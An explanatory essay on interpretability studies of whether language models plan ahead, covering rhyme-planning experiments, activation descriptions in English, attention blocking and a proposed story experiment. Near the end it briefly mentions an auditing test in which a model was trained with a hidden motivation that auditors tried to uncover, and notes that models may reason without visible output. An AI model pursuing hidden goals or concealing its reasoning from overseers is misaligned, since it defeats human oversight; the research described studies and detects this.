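Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

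An important part of the circuit led back to the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped produce the last word of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem. They did this at each token in turn. It affected the last word only when they did it at the line break, and not when they did it at a word in the second line.

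The middle of the line gave the best evidence of backward planning. The circuit for the word "like" included the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for making a comparison. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Hunger can be called a habit without the "like" needed to compare it to a rabbit, so the sentence's structure had to change well before its last word.

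The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but does include a meadow that "green" can describe. Other lines are clumsier, such as one about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line shown as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

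The 70 per cent figure shows that Haiku can follow a plan inserted at the line break, but not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the rest, their transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. The carrot couplet is stronger evidence than the 25 poems that Haiku makes its own plans, because suppressing features that were already active changed the line. But it is only one couplet, and Lindsey and colleagues say their circuits give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

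### Where other models keep the rhyme

Because Haiku is proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it, but several groups have tried similar ones on open models. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the second line. The gap grew with size in Gemma-3, from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

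Patching showed that not all three families make a plan at the line break, although the probes alone suggested that they all do. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced a token's activations at every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
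| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. When layers were patched one at a time, changing the last word's activation changed the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 this largely stopped working, and changing the line break's activation began to work instead, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. The model had evidently copied the rhyme information from the word to the line break, and its later text depended on that copy.

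Attention copies the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. A model's attention step consists of many separate heads, each with its own way of selecting earlier tokens to draw on. Ma and Rui picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word. They ran the model with only the last word's activation changed, saved what these heads contributed to the line break, and inserted those contributions into an otherwise normal run. The second line took the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced the whole activation. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

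These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. But steering with average differences, which used many more prompts, led to the same conclusion. *What's the plan?*, by Jim Maar and colleagues, also supports the finding for Gemma-3-27B. Steering at the last word could change the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and an older model, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

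A similar experiment on two smaller models shows how easy it is to misread the location of an effect. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B a four-line poem that was complete except for its last word. Adding a feature for "around" at the final token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46 per cent. Adding it anywhere else had almost no effect. A graph of these results has a single sharp spike, much like the one for Haiku.

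In Haiku, though, the spike is at the line break, when the model still has a whole line to write. In Gemma 2 2B, it is just before the model produces the word, so there is no text in between to prepare. Jacopin first called this a planning site but renamed it a "commitment site" in a July 2026 revision, after further experiments showed that the same change at the line break had no effect in either of the small models.

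### Looking back or carrying something forward

Steering at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. Suppose a model computes the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, by attending back to the last word of the first. If an investigator has altered the activation at "fright" to resemble the one at "fear", the model will retrieve the altered activation and rhyme with "fear".

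The same thing could happen in a ring. If a researcher changed the activation at "poison" in the first part of the St George legend so that it represented fire, the legend might end with rain instead of a healing spring. The early activation would have caused the ending, but only in the way that part A normally causes A'.

An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning because the line break itself contains no rhyme. If changing the activation there changes the last word, the model must have computed something from the first line and stored it there for later use. Gemma-3-27B shows this effect, and Qwen3-32B apparently doesn't.

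But Gemma may only be carrying a copy of the sound "-ight" forward to the line break. Three of its five heads attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui measured whether patching changed the rhyme, not whether it selected a particular word. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" represented more than a copied sound, since neither word was in the prompt. In a ring, the comparable difference would be between storing the fact that the town was poisoned and representing a healing spring that the text hasn't mentioned yet.

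A model can also prepare for a rhyme while looking back at the earlier rhyme word. If it attends to "fright" several times while writing the second line, it could use that sound to choose words that lead up to "night". So knowing where the rhyme is stored doesn't settle whether the model plans backward, and an investigator also has to test the words in between.

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

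Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per group to compute the steering vectors and 20 for testing, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line. Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly, except in two models that rhymed badly to begin with.

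Given a first line ending with "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge after "above", several words before the rhyme, and "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light".

Maar and colleagues measure this kind of preparation with a regeneration test, which removes the first line and asks the model to supply the last word again. In every model, the regenerated word had the intended rhyme more often than chance. Models regenerated the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they regenerated the original rhyme from ordinary lines. The researchers conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan, though more weakly than larger ones.

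Steering had a similar effect when models answered questions. Each pair of answers included one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", such as "heart" and "eye". Steering a model towards "heart" at the question mark made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it had written the noun. This worked in all 23 models.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about couplets. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. At the end of the first line, they set the features for the original rhyme to −3 times their normal strength and added the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their normal strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas it rhymed about 60 per cent of the time without steering. This met their definition of forward planning, and the words in the middle of the line changed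 too.

To test whether the changed words helped, the researchers removed the last word from the model's original second line and from its steered one, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the changed words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered line. It was equally likely to do so after either line, so the steered line was no better as preparation than the original.

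This seems to contradict the regeneration results, especially since both studies included Qwen-3 models. Part of the explanation is that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, whereas Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering. A model that can get the rhyme directly from the first line has less need for hints in the second. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one model.

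| What the model can use to choose the last word | New rhyme after the original line | New rhyme after the steered line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The second line only | 5% | 25% |
| The second line, the first line and steering | 40% | 41% |

A study would find backward planning if it measured only the top row, but almost none if it measured only the bottom row. In this example, the steered line does lead towards the new rhyme, but its effect doesn't show when a stronger source of the same information is available.

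The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen used a set of rules to find rhyme features, but the rules missed many of them, so the steering may have left some of the old rhyme in place. Only about 40 per cent of the steered lines rhymed as intended, and the failures would make the steered lines look less well prepared on average. Maar and colleagues tried many layers and both positions, and kept the best combination for each model and pair of rhymes.

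The standards also differ. Maar and colleagues require only that the words in between make the goal more likely, while Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the planned rhyme better than the words the model would otherwise have written. The stricter standard is better for testing a ring, because a first half can make an ending somewhat more likely just by being about the right subject.

Both studies suggest that much of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the end of the first line at every word of the second, but usually affect the model's choice of word only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, replacing the two heads' outputs reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on which continuation the model preferred.

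Qwen-3 14B sometimes has features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night", shortly before it writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested such features outside poetry by amplifying them while models continued 100 simple stories. The larger models often produced the word together with a phrase that fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly Hanna and Ameisen amplified them.

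The clearest backward planning in Qwen-3 covers an even shorter distance. When asked to complete sentences like the one about the accountant, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five improved performance on sentences they had got wrong. A representation of "accountant" had therefore shaped the word before it, but this was a single word with only two possible forms.

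### Reading a plan in words

Transcoders limit an investigator to the features they happen to have learned. A newer method turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the model they want to study and make two modified copies of it, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a single activation from the original model, without the text it came from, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

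loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. During reinforcement learning, the verbaliser receives a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers skipped a preliminary stage of training, some runs degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. So they first train the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and later penalise it if its writing drifts too far. The finished systems account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

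Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". To test whether this reflected a plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations to steer Opus at the line break. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

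The test succeeded only about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common. Some lines were incoherent, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku. For Haiku, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could use the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or extend over several tokens.

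The "ferocious mouse" line is reasonable evidence that the activation affects the ending, but poor evidence of backward planning, because its opening, "His hunger was like a", suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. Changing "rabbit" to "habit" would have been more informative, since the earlier experiment on Haiku showed that those two words need different sentences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that steering with a vector for "mouse" might also make a model more likely to mention mice in any text. A separate experiment partly avoids this problem. They asked Opus for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the description of one activation in the instructions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference between the original and edited versions. Opus gave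 odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention a specific number. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and apparently did not occur in the public version of the model.

The descriptions also include made-up details. The description for the carrot couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. General statements about the subject were more reliable than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. A mention of "some kind of cure" at ten tokens in a row would therefore be better evidence than one mention of a healing spring.

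Readers can easily check the verbaliser's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no similar way to check its claims about a plan. Like a probe, the verbaliser may infer a cure from an activation that represents only a poisoned town, and its fluent English makes the inference more persuasive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends looking for themes instead of trusting single claims, and confirming findings with other methods.

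Compute is less of an obstacle for short stories than for most uses. The verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,300-token story could take 650,000 tokens. This is manageable for a few stories, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator could use less compute by reading only the boundaries between parts, but might miss a plan stored elsewhere.

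Anthropic has used the method to audit Claude models before releasing them. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. The Qwen-3 models that planned so little in couplets may therefore be a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

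### Beyond a single line

Very little causal evidence exists about planning over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen mention that Nainani and colleagues looked for planning circuits in Gemma 2 2B when it writes code. When Hanna and Ameisen themselves tried to change which animal appears in a story, they usually failed, even though the animal was only a sentence away. Maar and colleagues report that when Gemma-3-27B answers harder questions, it makes a verb agree with a noun it has not yet written, which suggests that it plans several tokens ahead. No published study appears to have changed an ending a paragraph or more away by altering an unwritten plan.

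The methods also become harder to use as the distance grows. A couplet has two obvious places to intervene, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In a story, the ending may depend on hundreds of earlier tokens, and the model can attend to all of them. If the plan for the ending is stored in several places, changing it in one place may do nothing. This problem arises even within a couplet. When Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time, the rhyme did not measurably change. Replacing the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing all five often changed the rhyme.

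## Running the internal test on a ring and reading the result

The experiment proposed below extends the methods used on couplets to an eleven-part story. At 80 words a part, the story has 880 words, or roughly 1,150 tokens. The rhyme in the couplets of *Where's the Plan?* came about eight tokens after the line break, while about 940 tokens separate the end of A from the start of A' in the story. Even E and E', on either side of the pivot, are about 105 tokens apart.

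The test requires a model with open weights, because the investigator has to save and replace activations. Any visible reasoning should be turned off. Gemma-3-27B is a sensible first choice because it was the only open model in that study to make much use of a rhyme stored at the line break, and a model that doesn't retain a rhyme over one line is unlikely to retain an ending over ten paragraphs. Newer and larger open models should be tested next.

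### One story with two endings

The investigator starts with two prompts that differ only in the closing scene. For example, a town's well might go bad in part A. In one ending a new spring cures the sick, and in the other a doctor arrives by ship and cures them. Either ending would complete the ring.

If the model wrote the two stories separately, they would also differ in names and events, and a swapped activation would carry those differences. The steps below avoid this by giving both runs the same opening text.

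1. Have the model write the story under the spring prompt, and stop it at the end of a part, such as C.
2. Run the model on the doctor prompt followed by the same parts A to C, word for word. In both runs, save the activations at the line break that ends each part.
3. Return to the spring run, replace the activation at the end of C with the one from the doctor run, and let the model write the rest.
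4. Record whether a doctor now appears in the closing part.
5. Show parts D to B' to readers who don't know about the swap, and ask which ending these parts lead up to.
6. Repeat at other boundaries, and in the opposite direction, since parts written for the spring may already hint at it.

The earliest boundary at which the swap works is a rough measure of how far ahead the model plans. If the swap works only at the end of B', the model probably planned the ending just before writing it.

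A swap can also change the ending by disrupting the model. Ma and Rui checked for this by inserting a list of zeros, or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both produced the new rhyme at a negligible rate at most. A story needs one more control, an activation from a prompt with a third ending, such as the townspeople moving away. If that also produces doctors, the swap is only suppressing the spring ending, and the doctor is the model's next most likely ending.

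Step 5 needs a stricter standard than the one used for short texts. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* counts a feature as planning if it represents a later word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later word. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to write code that sorts pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. With the feature for "1" suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and it never wrote the "1". The comma prepared for the "1" by making room for the instruction that contains it. In a story, almost any disturbance will change some of the 560 words between C and A', so the changes count as evidence of planning only if they suit the new ending.

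The investigator can check the readers' judgement by removing the swap and the prompt, then measuring which ending is more probable given parts D to B' alone. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on couplets. When they gave models the altered middle of a line but stopped steering, the models produced the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The first line, which sets that rhyme, was still in the context, so a story test should hide everything before D.

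### Letting the model choose the ending

The spring prompt still mentions a spring after the swap, and the model can reread it at any later token, so the swap could fail even if the activation at the end of C had held a plan. An unswapped story that ends with a spring isn't evidence of a plan either. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* labels such cases "can't say" and leaves them out of its figures.

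In a second version of the experiment, each prompt asks for a ring and describes the setting but leaves the ending open. The two prompts in a pair must still differ, because identical text produces identical activations. One might put the town in limestone hills, where a spring is likely, and the other might put it beside a harbour, where a ship's doctor is likely. The investigator would sample perhaps twenty endings from each prompt, keep the pairs whose prompts clearly tend to produce different endings, and swap activations as before.

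A successful swap might transfer only the harbour, from which the model later works out the doctor. To test this, the investigator can take the activation from another prompt that favours a doctor for a different reason, such as the mayor's daughter studying medicine abroad. If swapping in that activation produces a doctor who has nothing to do with the mayor, the activation probably represents a doctor and not just the clue.

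Anthropic's method of describing activations in English could suggest which endings and boundaries to try, and trained versions are available for several open models. The descriptions can be wrong, so a mention of a doctor would only be a reason to run the swap.

### Hiding the first half from the second

Swapping activations tests whether a particular boundary affects the ending. Attention blocking tests whether the second half needs to reread the first. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it under the name attention knockout. An attention head gives each earlier token *j* a score *s*ⱼ, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

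weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all visible tokens *k*

Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information passes directly from that token at that layer. Geva and colleagues used this on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 or GPT-J should complete with "Apple". Stopping the last token from attending to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

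For the ring, the investigator would block attention from parts E' to A' to all the words and punctuation of parts A to F, but leave the six line breaks that end those parts visible. The prompt must not mention the trouble in part A, or the model could get that information from the prompt. The block should cover every head and layer, since information can pass through any that are left open. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks several layers at once for this reason. The block should also start at the first token of E', because any unblocked token could carry information from the first half to later tokens.

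*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gives an example of such a leak. In models that answer questions about images, blocking attention from the final token to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent in one arrangement. Tokens between the question and the answer had already picked up the question's content. In the ring test, only the six line breaks should be able to do this.

The results might look like this, with invented figures.

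| What the second half can see of the first | Closing parts that specifically answer part A |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 60% |
| The six line breaks only | 35% |
| Nothing | 20% |

The bottom row shows how often the model would answer part A by luck, for example because many stories end with a cure. The middle row is 15 points higher, which would be evidence that the line breaks carried something forward. If the middle row also fell to 20 per cent, look-back would be the likelier explanation for the answers in the top row.

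But the line breaks may carry forward information about the first half rather than a plan for the second. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) restricted Llama 3 8B's attention to the first three tokens, the nearest 256, and the punctuation and line breaks in between. The model scored 77.2 per cent on school arithmetic problems, almost the same as with full attention. It scored 68.6 per cent when the distant punctuation and line breaks were hidden too. A line break could therefore store the fact that the well went bad, and the model could generate the cure only when it reaches part A'. The investigator still has to swap activations to find out whether a line break represents the cure.

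### Damage from blocking

If specific answers disappear, the block may simply have damaged the model's writing. Blocking a token sets its weight to zero and raises the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The model therefore loses one source and also relies more on the others.

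An alternative is to keep the weights and set only the blocked token's contribution to zero, but this can change the model's output more than blocking does. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two methods on the start token of a robot-control model. Blocking changed the robot's final actions less than zeroing did in all 15 starting positions, although on average it disturbed the attention step more.

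There are several ways to estimate the damage:

- Block something irrelevant. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between named options, blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control. For a ring, the investigator could put 480 words of unrelated text before the story and hide those instead.
- Count what breaks. *Back to the Question* (2026) reports the share of correct answers that become wrong under blocking. The equivalent for a story would be errors that have nothing to do with the first half, such as garbled sentences.
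- Hide one part at a time. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the connection between an item and the identity associated with it, and compares this with blocking the connection to a different identity. If A' depends on look-back, hiding A should damage it more than hiding C.
- Leave the first few tokens of the prompt visible. Chen and colleagues found that models predicted long texts noticeably worse without them.

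In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in 20 pieces of written reasoning, which were longer than this ring and averaged about 4,200 tokens. They hid one sentence at a time from everything after it and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. They warn that the method assumes blocking doesn't push the model into unusual behaviour. As a check, they also had the model replace sentences with different ones and continue from there. The two measures correlated only modestly, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

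*ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the blocking on two models with 32 billion parameters. Using the scores to identify which earlier steps a step depended on was not significantly better than picking the nearest ones. This is a particular concern for a ring, because A' answers A, the part furthest from it. Blocking is probably more useful here for comparing whole conditions than for tracing links between sentences.

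### What each result would mean

The table combines the swap with a probe. The probe should count as having decoded the ending only if it beats the text-only baseline. "Between" means the parts after the swap and before the closing part.

| Probe reads the ending early | Swap changes the ending | Parts between prepare for it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Latent planning from that boundary onwards |
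| Yes | Yes | No | Forward planning only |
| Yes | No | No | The activation predicts the ending, but there is no sign that the model uses it there |
| No | Yes | Yes | Probably latent planning in a form the probe can't read |
| No | Yes | No | The activation affects the ending, but it may carry only a clue |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | The activation shapes the middle, but something later decides the ending |
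| No | No | No | No evidence of a plan at that boundary |

Whatever the result, the investigator can't say whether the model planned if the ending is already in text that the model can see or if the swap makes the story incoherent.

A result applies only to the model, task and boundary tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" for the carrot line, but Gemma 2 2B, given the same line, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* classes this as improvisation, because the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. When Gemma 2 2B wrote code, it switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next. A model might likewise plan the ending of one story and improvise the ending of another.

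### How many stories to write

Suppose 20 per cent of the stories would end with a doctor anyway, and the investigator wants to detect a rise to 35 per cent after the swap. The usual aims are an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of stories needed in each condition is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

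Here *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35 and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The values 1.96, for the 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power, come from the normal distribution. The numerator is about 3.10 and the denominator is 0.0225, so *n* is 138. The two bottom rows of the blocking table have the same percentages, so they would need the same number of stories.

Those 138 stories have to be independent, and repeated samples from one prompt are not. If the harbour prompt strongly suggests a doctor, twenty stories from it mostly show the same thing twenty times. A standard correction multiplies the sample by

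1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of stories per prompt and ρ is how strongly stories from the same prompt resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With 20 stories per prompt and an invented ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, and each condition needs about 925 stories from 47 prompts. Writing one story for each of 138 prompts would be cheaper.

Ma and Rui drew 20 samples from each of their five pairs of prompts. The success rate at the line break averaged 63 per cent and ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. Treating the 100 couplets as independent would give an interval of about 54 to 72 per cent around that average. They resampled whole pairs instead, which gave the wider published interval of 48 to 78 per cent.

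Testing many places also produces false alarms. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so ten boundaries give 620 places to swap an activation, and about 31 would pass at the 5 per cent level by chance. Testing individual features makes the problem far worse. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with about 16,000 features per token, so a 100-token text allows about 42 million tests (the planning study prints 4.2 million). That study keeps only features that help to produce the next token. This filter could discard the plan for a ring, because a feature that represents an idea for A' may have no effect on the next word of part B.

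It would be better to find promising places with a small set of pilot stories and then test only those places on new stories. Pochinkov and colleagues had a 42-layer model write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. When they mixed the activations from the two versions at the paragraph break, layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on which subject came next. The equivalent depth in Gemma-3-27B is roughly layers 37 to 52, and the rhyme swap worked best at layer 33, so a pilot could cover layers 30 to 52. Testing one layer at all ten boundaries would then require 235 stories per condition instead of 138, because the 5 per cent significance level is divided by ten.

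### Reading a negative result

Swapping activations at one line break could miss a plan that is spread over many tokens, and blocking the text would also hide most of such a plan. Because both runs contain the same words up to the swap, the investigator can also replace the activations at every token of part C, or of parts A to C. If only a larger swap works, the plan probably isn't stored at the boundary alone.

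The model may also remake its plan at each paragraph, which would fit Pochinkov and colleagues' finding that the next topic becomes readable mainly at the paragraph break. In that case, a doctor inserted at the end of C might influence part D but disappear when the model planned its ending again. Repeating the swap at the ends of C, D and E would help to test this. A swap at the end of B' would not help, because an activation inserted just before the closing part can change the ending without any long-range plan.

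The tools may be too weak. In one of Anthropic's tests, automated auditors tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the tool that describes activations, and less than 3 per cent without it. The motivation was present in every case, so most of the failures reflect the limits of the tools rather than anything about the model.

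A negative result is stronger evidence against planning when the test is better at detecting real plans. Suppose an investigator initially puts the probability of planning at 50 per cent, and the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the test would detect a real plan 80 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers that probability to about 17 per cent. If it would detect one only 15 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 47 per cent.

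A negative result is more convincing when the same tool has worked elsewhere in the same model. Llama-3.1-70B didn't respond to swaps at the line break, and this is informative because swapping the last word of the first line usually changed its rhyme. In the story, the investigator can swap the activations at the closing scene in the prompt, where the ending is certainly present. If this changes the spring to a doctor but swaps at the ends of A to E do nothing, the model probably rereads its instructions when it needs them. If the swap in the prompt also fails, the experiment hasn't tested planning.

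Shorter rings would help to locate the limit. The investigator could start with a couplet, move on to five parts of 20 words each, and then lengthen the story until the swap stops working. A failure at 940 tokens is more informative if the same method worked at 100.
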